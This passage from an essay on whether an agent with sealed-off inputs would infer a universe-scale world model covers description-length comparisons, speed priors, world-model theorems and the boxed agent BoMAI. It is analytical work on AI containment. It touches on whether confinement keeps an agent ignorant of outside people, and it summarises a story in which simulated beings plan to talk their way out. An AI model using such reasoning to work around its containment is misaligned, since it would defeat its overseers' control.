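**A game with human artwork.** If a modern game contains a gigabyte of pictures, voices and music, or 8 billion bits, and the universe-scale program is again 250,000 bits longer than the local one, it gives the shorter total description if it shortens the artwork by more than 0.003%. It could do this by using regularities from the outside world. The faces all have human proportions, most shadows fit a single position of the sun, and the characters speak a language with its own history. A local program could include rules for faces, shadows and English too, but it would then describe much of the world outside the game, even if it were still called local. The saving stops growing once the agent has seen all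 the artwork, so if it hasn't reached 250,000 bits by then, replaying the same levels won't make the universe-scale model the shorter one.

*Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science* uses the example of a roadside video camera, whose footage a program can compress well only if it includes a model of cars. Much of that model can be local, covering what cars look like and how fast they drive along this road, but the local program still has to list when they arrive. Suppose 500 cars arrive a day and each arrival takes 100 bits to record, for a total of 50,000 bits a day. In a deterministic universe, a complete simulation would predict every arrival and make up a 250,000-bit disadvantage in five days. If chance limits the simulation to saving a tenth of those bits, by predicting the effects of weather, public holidays and roadworks elsewhere, the crossover takes 50 days. If the local program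 can get nine-tenths of that saving from a stored calendar and some traffic statistics, it takes 500 days. All of these numbers are guesses, but the crossover would come eventually unless very little happened in the camera's view.

**Internet text.** The surroundings of an agent that reads a text feed consist of little more than the feed, so a local model would cover spelling, grammar and common phrases. But thousands of texts in the feed report the same events, like the newspaper and the television in the living room. Suppose a model of the world saves only a hundredth of a bit per character compared with the best model of language alone. After 25 million characters, a fortieth of the Wikipedia text that Delétang and colleagues used, the savings offset 250,000 bits of extra model length. Over a large part of the internet, U hardly matters, and *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*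 (2024) makes the same point about the length of a language model's parameters. Experiments are needed to determine what models trained on that much text learn about the world.

An agent may have several of these inputs at once, and its observation channel includes all of them. A commenter on *Message Length* suggests that someone who has run out of short, self-contained theories for a stream of bits should look for similarities with everything else in the world, whose complexity they have already accounted for. The stream might, for example, be a Russian poem in binary. Similarly, if an agent reads the news and also plays a closed game, it may already have a universe-scale model that it uses to predict the news. It can then describe the game by adding a pointer to the game's place in that model, which for an elaborate game may take fewer bits than writing out the code. Isolating the game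 therefore has little effect on the agent's model of the world if the agent can still read the news.

### How little data could be enough?

A local model can always list its data uncompressed, so the universe-scale model can save at most n bits on n bits of data. With the assumed figures, the universe-scale model therefore needs at least 250,000 bits of data to be shorter, which is slightly more than one uncompressed frame from an Atari game. The actual requirement will be higher because real data are redundant and a local model can predict much of what they contain, but it could still be much lower than most people would guess.

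Eliezer Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) argues for a low number. Stars across the galaxy begin to brighten or dim, one a second, and over about a month and a half the changes give 4,194,304 bits. Scientists notice that the bits form groups of 32, that the pattern nearly repeats every 512 groups, and that neighbouring groups resemble each other, and conclude that the message is something like a picture. After years of work, two theories remain: that the picture shows objects in a five-dimensional space, or that it encodes a cellular automaton, a system like the Game of Life. Ten years later a second picture arrives, and its first 128 bits are enough to favour the five-dimensional theory. Over many more pictures, the scientists work out much of the physics of the senders' world and become fairly sure that their own universe is a simulation running there. They also conclude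 from the senders' clumsy language lessons that the senders are not very intelligent, and begin planning how to persuade them to let humanity out.

Yudkowsky makes a similar claim about a real camera. He writes that an ideal reasoner connected to a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple, though perhaps not as its leading one. He accepts that one more bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, that a redundant message carries no more information than its compressed version, and that a bit uncorrelated with something reveals nothing about it. The last limit means that his reasoner would learn nothing about the outside from a perfectly isolated channel, and his argument is about how quickly it would learn from a connected one.

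A contest in 2022 tested people on a message of this kind. The organiser published a file of numbers with a backstory about aliens and gave readers two weeks to explain it. They needed two days, according to *alien message contest solution*. The program that generated the file kept a queue of numbers, repeatedly took two of them, x and y, from the front, and added xy + 1, x − y and y − x at the back. It halved any number that grew too large. The organiser later thought the task had been too easy. The numbers were in a standard computer format, which readers recognised, and the file contained every step of the process, whereas a real observer gets only a few measurements of a much larger system. The contest is good evidence that people can recover a small closed rule from its complete output, but much weaker evidence about inferring a world from three frames of video.

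In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), the computational physicist who writes as titotal disputes the claim about the apple. Titotal agrees that the first few frames rule out an enormous number of possible worlds, and that an AI could plausibly work out from them that there are solid objects in three dimensions. But the returns diminish quickly, and once 20 frames have shown an apple falling with constant acceleration, the 21st adds almost nothing. The saving therefore stops growing long before the crossover, where it would equal the length that a theory of gravity adds to the model.

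Titotal adds that the relevant effects are too small to see. Two apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 2 × 10^−12 newtons, while a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with 0.02 newtons, ten billion times as much. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory, but he needed a 160-kilogram ball, a very sensitive balance and a cage to keep out the wind. An agent that could only watch apples would never see this attraction by accident.

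The two images in titotal's essay are also a trick, because the apple comes from a computer animation and the grass from a 3D graphics project, and neither one's code includes Newtonian gravity or general relativity. A reader on titotal's site notes that an animation need not follow any physics. Other commenters reply that the models for the apple and the grass must have come from somewhere, and that some intelligent being decided to make the pictures and show them. This reply is fair, and it applies equally to the game with human artwork, since an artist's apple is good evidence that artists exist and have seen fruit in daylight, even though it is poor evidence about gravity.

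Some commenters on the essay think the laws of physics would take up little of the description. One argues that most of it would be bridge rules, which have to cover the camera, the planet and the existence of apples, and expects an ideal reasoner to prefer more complicated laws if they make those rules simpler. Another guesses that the rules would fit into about a megabyte and that a gigabyte of video might be enough to find them. A megabyte is 8 million bits, far more than the 300,000 assumed for U above, but a saving of 1 bit a second would still offset that in about three months.

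These estimates concern a video showing a forest, the ground and the sky. For the apple alone, titotal's strongest point is that much smaller theories explain the video just as well. To explain the fall by the attraction between masses, the agent must suppose an object out of view about 10^25 times heavier than anything it can see. It could instead assume that the ground exerts a constant force on everything, or that the camera is on a spaceship with constant acceleration. All three explanations fit the video, and more footage of the same apple would do very little to distinguish them.

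## What do the inputs settle about the world, and what do they leave open?

The same film of a falling apple could be recorded on a planet or in an accelerating spaceship. More varied data would eventually distinguish between many such explanations, but some predict the same observations whatever the agent does. One of these may still have a shorter program than another, so we can rank them by description length even though no experiment can test which is right.

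In *AI in a vat*, Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) work out what explanations of this kind have in common. They address the practical problem of testing an AI agent in a simulation that needs little computing power but that the agent can't distinguish from the real world. For a simple robot, a designer could in principle simulate the quantum dynamics of the whole planet, but most of that detail would make no difference to what the robot senses. The title alludes to an old thought experiment in which a computer feeds signals to a brain in a vat, which cannot tell that it has no body.

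### Interfaces and the machines behind them

An *interface* gives the probability of every sequence of observations for every sequence of actions an agent could take. Later actions cannot change the probabilities of earlier observations. The interface does not describe what produces the observations. Rosas and colleagues use "world model" for anything that could produce them, meaning a hidden state that changes over time and, together with the agent's current action, fixes the probabilities of the current observation.

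A *transducer* is a simple machine that can run such a model. It has a set of memory states. At each step it receives an action, and the action and current state determine the probabilities of its output and next state. Every interface has at least one transducer, because a machine can use the entire history of actions and observations as its state. The number of states in that machine grows without limit as the history gets longer.

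*Bisimulation* can shrink a transducer by merging states that behave alike. Two states can merge if, for every action, they give the same probabilities for the next observation and for moving into each group of merged states. The merged machine has the same interface as the original, but its size can depend on the starting machine, as a deck of cards shows.

### A robot that sees only colours

Rosas and colleagues describe a robot that handles a deck of cards but sees only whether the top card is red or black. At each step, the robot either moves the top card to the back or shuffles the deck. Rosas and colleagues give the deck 13! possible orders, or about 6 billion, the number for 13 cards. They then replace the deck with a count of the red and black cards seen since the last shuffle, which takes only about 13², or 169, states. The robot can use this count to work out the chance that the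 next card is red.

The count is no longer enough once the cards start to repeat. Suppose the robot goes through a full pack of 26 red and 26 black cards without shuffling. After 52 draws the first card is back on top, and the colours repeat in the same order. A robot that remembers the order can now predict every colour with certainty, but one that kept only the count can do no better than an even guess, because the count at this point is always 26 red and 26 black. A perfect predictor has to remember the order from the start, since "red, then black" and "black, then red" lead to different predictions for the 53rd draw. Counting is enough only if the pack is always shuffled before it runs out.

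For a full pack, the possible models compare as follows.

| What the state records | Number of states | Does it give the right probabilities? | Can the robot know the current state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The order of all 52 cards | 8 × 10^67 | Yes | No |
| The pattern of colours in the pack | 5 × 10^14 | Yes | Only once it knows every colour |
| The colours seen since the last shuffle, in order | 10^15 | Yes | Always |
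| The numbers of red and black cards seen | 729 | Only on the first pass | Always |

Bisimulation reduces the full card order to the colour pattern. Swapping the king of hearts with the three of diamonds changes nothing that the robot can ever see, so bisimulation merges the two orders. The robot's record of colours seen needs about twice as many states as the colour pattern, because it also has to cover the times when the robot doesn't yet know what is in the rest of the pack. For example, a deck with one red card and one black card has two possible patterns, but the robot's memory needs three states: red on top, black on top, and not yet known.

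### The smallest model an observer can track

The record of colours seen is an example of an *epsilon-transducer*. To build one for any interface, put two histories in the same state if they give the same probabilities for all future observations, whatever the agent does next. Each state is then a *belief state*, a summary of past observations that is enough for the best possible prediction of future ones. (Rosas and colleagues relate these states to a geometric structure that other researchers have found inside transformers.)

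The uniqueness theorem for the epsilon-transducer covers every model whose states contain no information about future observations beyond what the agent's history already provides. Merging the states of any such model as far as possible always produces the epsilon-transducer, apart from the labels on the states. The epsilon-transducer is therefore the smallest model that an observer could keep up to date while predicting perfectly.

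Models that contain more information than the observer has can be smaller than models that don't. The colour pattern of the pack is an example. It includes colours that the robot has not seen yet, and no transducer for the robot's interface has fewer states. For other interfaces, merging can leave redundant states, and Rosas and colleagues know of no general method for finding the smallest transducer. They describe a method that always reaches a minimum by allowing negative numbers in place of probabilities, but a simulation cannot draw events with negative probability.

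The theorem also assumes that the interface is fixed in advance and that the agent predicts it perfectly. A real agent has one finite record and must guess the interface from it. If its predictions are slightly wrong, it may have merged histories that a perfect predictor would distinguish, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a trained system contains the epsilon-transducer.

Agents with the same interface can have very different models of the world. One robot might model its inputs as a pack of cards. Another might model them as a ring of 52 coloured beads behind a small window, with one button that turns the ring and another that restrings it at random. A third might have a universe-scale model that includes the factory that printed the cards and the person who put them on the table. If all three predict perfectly, they give the same probabilities for every colour after every sequence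 of actions, and their beliefs reduce to the same epsilon-transducer.

An agent whose input channel is connected to the outside world needs belief states that distinguish more of that world. If the agent is watching a street through a camera, rain approaching from the next county changes the probabilities of what the camera will record, so a perfect predictor needs different belief states for different weather reports. Events in a distant galaxy that never affect the camera or anything it records need no separate states. The inputs therefore settle which differences in the outside world matter for prediction, but leave open what the world behind those differences consists of and whether anything exists beyond it.

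### Fewest states or shortest program?

The epsilon-transducer has the fewest states of any model that an observer can track, but it need not have the shortest program. The number of states measures how much memory a model needs. A robot needs about 50 bits of memory to distinguish 10^15 belief states, but a program of a few lines can update all of them because it only has to store a list of colours and look up the right entry.

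The number of states a machine needs can be very different from the length of its program. A machine that outputs the digits of π needs infinitely many states, although its program fits on a line. Because π is irrational, no two positions in its decimal expansion have the same continuation, so each position needs its own state. A biased coin needs only one state, because past tosses don't affect later ones, but if its probability of heads has a million random decimal digits, an exact program for it takes over 3 million bits.

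A universe-scale model resembles π in this respect, since its laws may be short but the number of its possible states is astronomical. Merging states whose differences don't affect one camera can only lower that number. But a table of the merged states and their transition probabilities could be far longer than the laws of physics, because it would have to spell out regularities that the laws generate. The merged model is therefore always preferable by number of states, but the whole universe may still have the shorter program. The Solomonoff prior depends on program length, so the epsilon-transducer doesn't determine which model has the higher prior probability.

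### What a capable agent must know

The argument so far has started from an agent's inputs, but another approach starts from what the agent can achieve. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that anyone who can observe how a sufficiently capable agent chooses its actions can reconstruct how its environment behaves, without looking inside the agent.

The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees the current one. Every state is reachable from every other, at least two actions are available, and the probability P that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′* never changes. The agent receives goals made of steps, such as "reach this state, then take this action, then reach that state next". A goal may offer several sequences of steps as alternatives, and its depth is the number of steps in the longest one. For every goal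 up to depth n, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible, where δ is its permitted failure rate.

The procedure for recovering P offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Suppose a robot stands in a lobby, and each time it presses the lift button there is a 30% chance that the doors open at once. An investigator who doesn't know this number tells the robot either to raise its left arm and then press the button 100 times, with the doors opening at once at most 40 times, or to raise its right arm and then do the same, with the doors opening at once more than 40 times. A capable robot raises its left arm. If the investigator lowers the limit to 20, it raises its right arm. By trying every limit, the investigator finds that the robot switches arms near 30, which gives an estimate of about 0.3. The estimate isn't exact, because near the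 switching point both goals have similar chances of success, and an imperfect robot can choose either without losing much.

Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate of P is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

With P = 0.3 and a failure rate of 0.1, the limit on the model's error is 0.068 for an agent that can handle goals of depth 101, and 0.0068 at depth 10,001. An agent that often fails can still reveal an accurate model if its goals are deep enough. Relative to P, the bound is much weaker for rare events. If P is 0.001, the permitted error at depth 101 is nearly five times P, so the agent's model might give the event zero probability.

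An agent whose goals depend only on the result of its next action needs no such model. Richens and colleagues construct an agent that is optimal for all such goals and show that its choices put no useful limits on P. They also tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their trained agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

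Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that choose at random. The failure rate must now be below one half. A robot that tossed a coin to decide which arm to raise would always have at least half the best chance of success, and its choices would reveal nothing about the lift. For an agent that can handle goals up to depth 2n + 1, the error is at most

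√( 2P(1 − P)L / n ) + 2L/(3n) + 1/n, where L = ln( 2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ) ).

With P = 0.3 and n = 100, this is 0.07 at a failure rate of 0.1 and 0.16 at a failure rate of 0.49. For agents that don't randomise, Cifuentes also gives a procedure with much simpler goals. Each goal offers only two sequences, such as the doors opening at once three times in a row or failing to do so ten times in a row. The error also shrinks faster, in proportion to (log n)/n.

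Cifuentes extends the result to partial observation, proving that the same bound holds when the agent sees only signals that depend on the state, even if every state gives the same signal. An agent that learns nothing about the state from its observations would then have to contain an accurate model of its environment.

This is because the goals still refer to the real states. They also have no deadline, so a blind robot can do as well as possible by choosing actions at random until it has pressed the lift button often enough. Its only real decision is which arm to raise at the start, and to choose well it must already act as if it knew the probability. The theorem assumes that the agent makes this decision well but does not show how it could have learned to. In the card example, a robot that met the assumption for goals about aces would have to choose as if it knew how often an ace comes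 up, although it could never learn from its inputs what an ace is. A designer would have had to build that knowledge in, or the robot would have had to be lucky.

Cifuentes points out that the result changes if the goals refer to observations. If every state gives the same signal, an agent can be optimal for all such goals without knowing anything about the underlying states. It is an open problem which parts of an environment can be recovered from an agent that is optimal for goals about observations, but the epsilon-transducer gives an upper limit on what the agent needs. Its belief states determine the probabilities of all future observations, so an agent that tracks them and its progress towards the goal has enough information to choose well. But people often want an agent to pursue goals about the world itself, and its observations may not determine whether those goals have been met.

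Both theorems start from a fixed set of states, and the recovered model covers only those states, so neither shows that a capable agent must model everything. In the experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the model consists of 2,000 probabilities. If the environment is a closed game, an agent can satisfy the assumptions with a model of the game and no information about the console or the building. Declaring the whole world to be the environment doesn't give us a universe-scale model either, because the proof requires every state to be reachable from every other, and some changes, such as burning a letter, can't be reversed. Richens and colleagues claim only that the agent's choices encode a model, which leaves open whether the agent uses it to plan.

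### Starting from the observer

Both approaches assume that an environment exists and address how much of it an agent must represent. Müller's egocentric theory in *Law without law* starts from the observer's state alone, a finite string of bits that contains everything the observer remembers and currently perceives. The probability of the next bit comes from a version of the Solomonoff prior, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

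Let μ be any rule that a program can use to calculate the probability of the next bit, and let K(μ) be the length of the shortest such program. Müller proves that, with probability at least 2^(−K(μ)), the observer's actual probabilities converge to those given by μ. This minimum is higher for simpler laws, but it is very small for any law of realistic length. For a rule of only 100 bits it is about 10^(−30), so the theorem doesn't show that any particular set of laws is likely. Müller doesn't know whether the probabilities must converge to some computable rule, though he expects that a weaker kind of lawfulness may always appear. The mathematics also covers only observers who never forget anything.

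When the probabilities converge to a simple rule μ, a short program can calculate μ. The program starts in a simple state, follows its instructions, takes in random bits and occasionally outputs a bit. These output bits are the observer's data. To predict the next one, it helps the observer to model the rest of the computation too, as people do when they infer from a few sights and sounds that a tiger is approaching. Müller identifies this computation with the observer's external world and compares its simple starting state to the Big Bang. A "locator function" extracts the observer's state from the computation, so it has the same role as a pointer.

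Several different computations can give the same probabilities, so Müller accepts that the description of the external world is not unique. In the same way, one robot can believe in cards and another in beads. The theory favors some descriptions over others because the shortest programs contribute most to the probabilities, but several programs may tie for shortest. Müller conjectures that the number of such ties has a fixed upper limit.

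In *Algorithmic idealism* (2024), Müller argues that his theory is not solipsistic, even though it begins with a single observer's data, because its basic objects are momentary states rather than observers. If you meet a friend, Bob, in your external world, that world's laws give probabilities for his next state, and the theory gives its own probabilities based on his state alone. Müller shows that the two sets of probabilities agree in the limit as Bob learns more bits, so you and Bob can come to share a world that neither of you had at the start.

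*Embodied observations from an intrinsic perspective can entail quantum dynamics* (2020) raises a different objection. A string of bits that lists the contents of an observer's memory looks like something an outside scientist would write down after examining the observer. On this view, Müller's starting point is a third-person description that doesn't mention the scientist. This is a serious problem for the claim that the first-person view is more fundamental than the world. It matters less for the mathematics, because the convergence theorem needs only a string of bits, regardless of who wrote it down.

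The theorem doesn't fix the size of the world that emerges, and Müller doesn't try to derive the known laws of motion from it. If every bit in an observer's state came from a small closed game, the probabilities could converge to those of the game, and the shortest program for them might describe only the game. The observer's entire external world, including its beginning, would then be that game.

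## What changes when computing time and memory are limited?

No computer in our universe could simulate the whole universe in full detail. Seth Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* estimates that all the matter in the visible universe could store about 10^90 bits and has performed at most about 10^120 elementary operations since the Big Bang. These figures limit what any computer could have done so far. They are also the minimum a quantum computer would need to simulate the universe, so it would have to be as large as the universe itself.

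Schmidhuber's *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* describes imaginary universes whose inhabitants could build a machine that simulates their own universe, slower by only a constant factor. Even a slightly slower machine would fall further behind every second, so it could reproduce old observations but never predict the next one.

### Adding a penalty for time

The comparisons between local and universe-scale models have so far counted only the bits in each program. Leonid Levin's complexity measure also counts running time:

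Kt(x) = the smallest value of length(p) + log2 time(p), over all programs p that output x,

where time(p) is the number of steps that p takes. Doubling the running time adds one bit.

The logarithm comes from a method of searching for programs. In phase i, the search runs each program of length ℓ ≤ i bits for 2^(i − ℓ) steps. A program that is one bit longer gets half as many steps, because there are twice as many programs of that length. The search first produces x in about phase Kt(x), after roughly 2^Kt(x) steps.

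The penalty is the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps, and it depends heavily on which program Alice sends for π. If she sends the series 4 × (1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + ...), each further correct digit takes ten times as many terms. Ten billion digits would take about 10^(10 billion) steps, which adds 33 billion bits, as many as the table of digits that her program was supposed to replace. A faster series makes the program slightly longer but needs only around 10^20 steps, which adds 66 bits.

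Schmidhuber's *speed prior* applies the same idea to probabilities. He postulates that the total probability of all data that take longer than t to compute is inversely proportional to t. One procedure that gives this distribution starts by tossing a coin until it lands heads. If that takes i tosses, the program may run for 2^i steps. Further tosses supply the program's bits, and this limit halves each time the program reads another bit. Each bit therefore reduces a program's weight twice, because the coin has to land the right way and because less time is left.

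Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, show that a program's weight in this distribution is roughly 2^(−2 × length) / time. They propose a variant in which each bit counts once, as it does in Levin's complexity:

S(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p)) / time(p), summed over the programs p whose output starts with x.

If a deterministic process generates the data in polynomial time (a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the data's length), the number of errors made by a predictor using this variant grows no faster than the logarithm of the data's length. However, calculating the predictions is slow, because Filan and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time algorithm computes either version of the speed prior.

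### Only 400 bits

The base-2 logarithm of 10^120 is about 399, so simulating the universe's entire history adds only about 400 bits, or 50 bytes, to the description length.

Lloyd's number is accurate enough for this purpose, because an error by a factor of a thousand would change the penalty by only about ten bits. He uses a theorem that the maximum number of distinguishable states a system can pass through per second is proportional to its energy. For a universe of density ρ and age t, this gives about ρc⁵t⁴/ħ operations, where c is the speed of light and ħ is the reduced Planck constant. His values of 10^−27 kilograms per cubic metre and 10^10 years give 2 × 10^119 operations.

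A local program also takes time to run. An Atari console goes through about 4 billion clock cycles in an hour, which adds 32 bits to the local program's time penalty, so the universe program's disadvantage is about 367 bits. In the earlier example, the universe-scale model was 250,000 bits longer than the local one, saved 1 bit a second and became shorter overall after 2.9 days. The time penalty would delay that by six minutes. If the model saved only 0.001 bits a second, it would take nearly eight years to become shorter overall, and the penalty would add four days. The penalty hardly grows after that, because another year of observation adds almost nothing to the logarithm of 10 billion years of simulation. Under Schmidhuber's original prior, time matters even less, since each bit of length counts double.

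I find no way around this for anyone who hoped that a mild preference for fast programs would keep an agent's model small.

 

Finding the program is much harder than running it. A blind search would need about 2^16,000 steps to find Hutter's conjectured 16,000-bit program for physics, while the simulation itself would take 2^399 steps. A logarithmic penalty gives little protection against programs in which the inhabitants of some other universe try to steer the predictions. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor doubts that a speed prior would remove hypotheses about such distant agents.

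### Quantum physics on an ordinary computer

The 400-bit figure is for a quantum computer, and an ordinary one may need vastly more time. In Tegmark's example of n silver atoms, the full quantum state can require 2^n numbers, one for each possible sequence of results. For 300 atoms, that is 2 × 10^90 numbers, more than the number of bits Lloyd thinks all matter could store. A direct simulation of 10^90 quantum bits would take roughly 2^(10^90) steps. The logarithm of that is 10^90 bits, and no camera recording will ever be long enough to save that many.

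Only an exponential slowdown has this effect. If an ordinary computer needed the square of Lloyd's number of operations, the penalty would only double, to 800 bits. A commenter on *It’s the program length that matters not it’s time or memory performance* expects a large penalty because simulating quantum mechanics seems to take exponential time. The essay *a computational complexity argument for many worlds* also assumes that ordinary computers can't match the speed of quantum ones, and describes this as generally accepted but unproven.

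Even if the assumption is correct, a camera's recording may depend very little on the hardest parts of the simulation. A program could approximate the air and the furniture and calculate exact quantum states only for small groups of particles. Groups of a thousand particles would then add about a thousand bits to the penalty. The program would also be longer, because it would need rules for when to approximate, and its predictions would be less accurate.

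The choice of reference computer matters more here than it did for length alone. An interpreter that lets an ordinary computer run programs written for a quantum one can be short but exponentially slow, so program lengths can be nearly the same on the two machines while running times differ by any amount. The many-worlds essay argues for an ordinary reference computer because a prior shouldn't depend on observations and because people worked out classical computation before quantum computation. One commenter accepts this as evidence but wouldn't be shocked if someone found an argument that quantum computation is the more natural starting point.

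The essay's own solution is to count observers per step of computation. A simulation of every quantum branch takes an enormous number of steps, but it also contains enormously many observers, so it uses few steps per observer. This doesn't help a program whose only task is to reproduce one camera's recording, because its whole running time is counted toward that single recording.

Schmidhuber instead concludes that our universe must be easy to compute. The short program he suggests for generating apparently random quantum events would then also have to be fast. He also infers that the probability of the universe lasting 2^n times as long as it has so far is at most 2^(−n). On the website Serious Science, he predicts that large quantum computers for breaking codes will not work well, though some machines that simulate quantum systems may. A commenter on the many-worlds essay points to machines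 with 50 interacting quantum bits that have computed functions out of reach of a classical supercomputer. That counts somewhat against Schmidhuber's view, but breaking codes is a much harder test.

### Steeper penalties

A penalty proportional to running time rules out the universe program on any kind of computer. The program takes 10^120 operations, so the penalty is 10^120 bits at one bit per operation and still 10^111 bits at one bit per billion operations. A universe-scale model that saves 1 bit a second for a year saves 32 million bits, which would outweigh the penalty only if each operation added less than 3 × 10^−113 bits.

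Penalizing memory has a similar effect. If each bit of memory adds one bit of penalty, the universe program's penalty is 10^90 bits and the Atari console's is 1,024. One design for confining an AI agent to a sealed room relies on a memory penalty for this reason. Steep penalties can also exclude models that people want an agent to have. If only speed counted, a table of past data would beat any program that calculated those data.

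An actual agent has fixed limits on time and memory, rather than a penalty for each step of computation. It can't use a program that exceeds them, however short the program is.

### Knowing about a world without simulating it

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compare two characters. Alexei plays a video game and can hold the entire game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to influence, so she is smaller than it and can't store an accurate, detailed model of it. Standard Bayesian reasoning starts with a collection of complete hypotheses about the world and rules out those that conflict with the evidence, but Emmy can't store even one of them.

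Demski and Garrabrant add that Emmy might still know the true laws of physics and the initial conditions but be able to work out their consequences only very roughly. By Hutter's count, the known laws fit on ten pages, which any phone can store, but storing the state of every particle or calculating what the particles do next would take far more memory or computing time.

Uncertainty about what one's own beliefs imply is called *logical uncertainty*, and it makes evidence harder to use. A hypothesis becomes more credible when it gave high probability to what then happens. If Emmy can't calculate what the laws of physics imply for the next frame from her camera, she doesn't know how much the frame supports them. The laws shorten her description of the recording only where she can find a quick way to apply them. There are many such shortcuts. For example, she can use a few lines about the Earth's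 rotation and tilt to predict when it will get light outside the window, without simulating the Sun's atoms.

A limited agent can therefore keep a coarse model of a wide world and add detail where predicting its data requires it. Suppose the street agent stores the weather as 20 bits for each square of a map. A map of the whole Earth takes 10 billion bits with squares 1 kilometre wide, but 1 million with squares 100 kilometres wide. Adding 1-kilometre squares for everything within 50 kilometres of the camera to the coarser map takes another 160,000 bits. The combined map leaves out most of the detail in the world's weather, but little that the camera could detect in the next hour.

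Demski and Garrabrant point out that nobody has a good theory of how to use several such models together. An agent has to decide when to switch from a model that needs little computation to an accurate one, how to translate between them, and what to do when they contradict each other. A commenter on *Embedded World-Models* adds that models can differ in more than their level of detail. One might group people by family, another by organisation and a third by ideology, and each would be useful for different problems.

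A coarse model of this kind falls between a local model and a universe-scale one. In a few hundred bits, it can include the facts that the street is in a city, the city is on a planet, and somebody installed the camera. For anyone trying to keep an agent ignorant of the people outside its room, whether the agent has these facts matters more than whether it could simulate the universe.

Another commenter on *Embedded World-Models* doubts that ideal theories are any guide to agents like Emmy. The Solomonoff prior combines all computable predictors by an uncomputable method, whereas any agent someone builds is just one of those predictors. A strong chess player may choose the same moves as someone who consults every possible player and weights their advice by past results, but the player isn't following that method, even approximately. Others reply that a theoretical ideal can suggest practical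 methods, as exhaustive search did for chess programs that look a few moves ahead. The objection is a good reason not to infer what a trained network contains from description lengths alone, though they can still show which regularities there are to find.

### What a limited observer can learn from data

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, build the limit on computation into the measurement of information. For a random dataset X, they consider only programs that finish within T steps and choose the program P with the smallest

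length(P) + the average of log2(1 / P(X)),

where P(X) is the probability that the program gives to the data. The length of the chosen program is the data's *epiplexity*, the amount of structure that an observer with this much computing power can extract. The second term is the *time-bounded entropy*, the part that such an observer can't predict. Together they are the familiar sum of a model and its unpredicted bits, with a time limit on the model.

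The difference from Levin's complexity is clearest for a secure pseudorandom generator, which expands a short secret key into a long string. The string's Levin complexity is low because a short, fast program containing the key can produce it, but an observer without the key can do little better than guess. Finzi and colleagues prove that such strings have almost the maximum time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity for observers limited to polynomial time.

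Two methods estimate epiplexity by training neural networks on the data. The simpler one adds up how far the loss is above its final value over the course of training. This estimate is low for random data, because the loss never falls, and for very simple data, because the loss falls almost at once. The simpler method isn't rigorous, and its estimates are typically several times higher than those of the other method, which is stricter but slower. The two usually rank datasets in a similar order, though.

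In one set of experiments, the networks saw a row of 64 cells from a one-dimensional cellular automaton and had to predict the row 48 steps later. Under rule 15, which produces repetitive patterns, they soon predicted perfectly and had little to learn. Under rule 30, they made no progress. Under rule 54, they improved slowly and steadily, and the estimated epiplexity was high. The three rules are almost equally short, so a rule's length is a poor predictor of how much a limited observer can learn from its results.

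Another experiment with rule 54 is a small version of the choice between simulating a universe and modelling it coarsely. One type of network predicted the final row directly, and another could work through the intermediate rows one at a time. With little computing power, the direct network gave the shorter total description, probably because it learned recurring patterns, such as shapes that travel along the row, and what happens when they collide. The direct network's epiplexity rose as it had more computing power to learn with. Above a certain threshold of computing power, the step-by-step network suddenly gave a much shorter description, probably because it had learned the rule itself and could apply it repeatedly.

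Finzi and colleagues suggest that natural data might also have such a threshold, above which a program could simulate the basic laws of physics. They think it is too high for any physical observer to reach. Below it, they expect more computing power to reveal more structure in the data, so an agent's model of the world would get longer as the agent became more capable.

The amount of structure also depends on the type of data and its order. In a comparison of equal amounts of web text, chess games and small images, text had the highest epiplexity and images the lowest. Over 99% of the information in the images was unpredictable detail. Chess games had higher epiplexity when the final position came before the moves, because the network then had to work out how the game could have reached that position. Networks trained in this order were also better at judging which side was ahead, and about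 as good at chess puzzles as networks trained with the moves first. Finzi and colleagues caution that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee that what a network learns will be useful for any particular task.

A model can learn more from data than the process that generated the data contains. A mystery writer can choose the murderer first and then plant the clues, but a reader who wants to predict the murderer's name has to infer it from the clues. Finzi and colleagues tested this by training networks on sequences of eight symbols, generated from a table of the probabilities that one symbol follows another. The networks received only part of the table. They learned to use that part and to estimate the rest from the sequence, although the program that generated the data did no estimation.

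Epiplexity also depends on what the learner already knows. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) applies the concept to simulations of financial crises. A risk model can learn a lot from these simulations even when the simulator is deterministic, but the epiplexity of the simulated data can fall sharply if the model also receives the simulator's code.

The same reasoning applies to AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. The rules of chess and the learning algorithm are both short, but the trained network stores megabytes of information about openings, tactics and the value of pieces. All of this information could be derived from the rules with enough computation. A model of a closed game can therefore be far longer than the game's program and still be entirely local.

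## Can a sealed room keep an agent's model to the room?

Penalising all of a model's memory would keep an agent from modelling the universe, but it might also exclude models that the agent needs for its work. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) instead describes BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), an agent in a sealed room, where the penalty applies only to the memory that a model uses while the door is shut. The aim is an agent with no reason to seek power outside the room.

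### The room and its episodes

BoMAI runs on a computer in a room with one door and a human operator. At each step, it displays a short text on a screen, and the operator types a short reply and a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator wants a new cancer treatment, for example, BoMAI might propose an experiment, and the operator would score the proposal.

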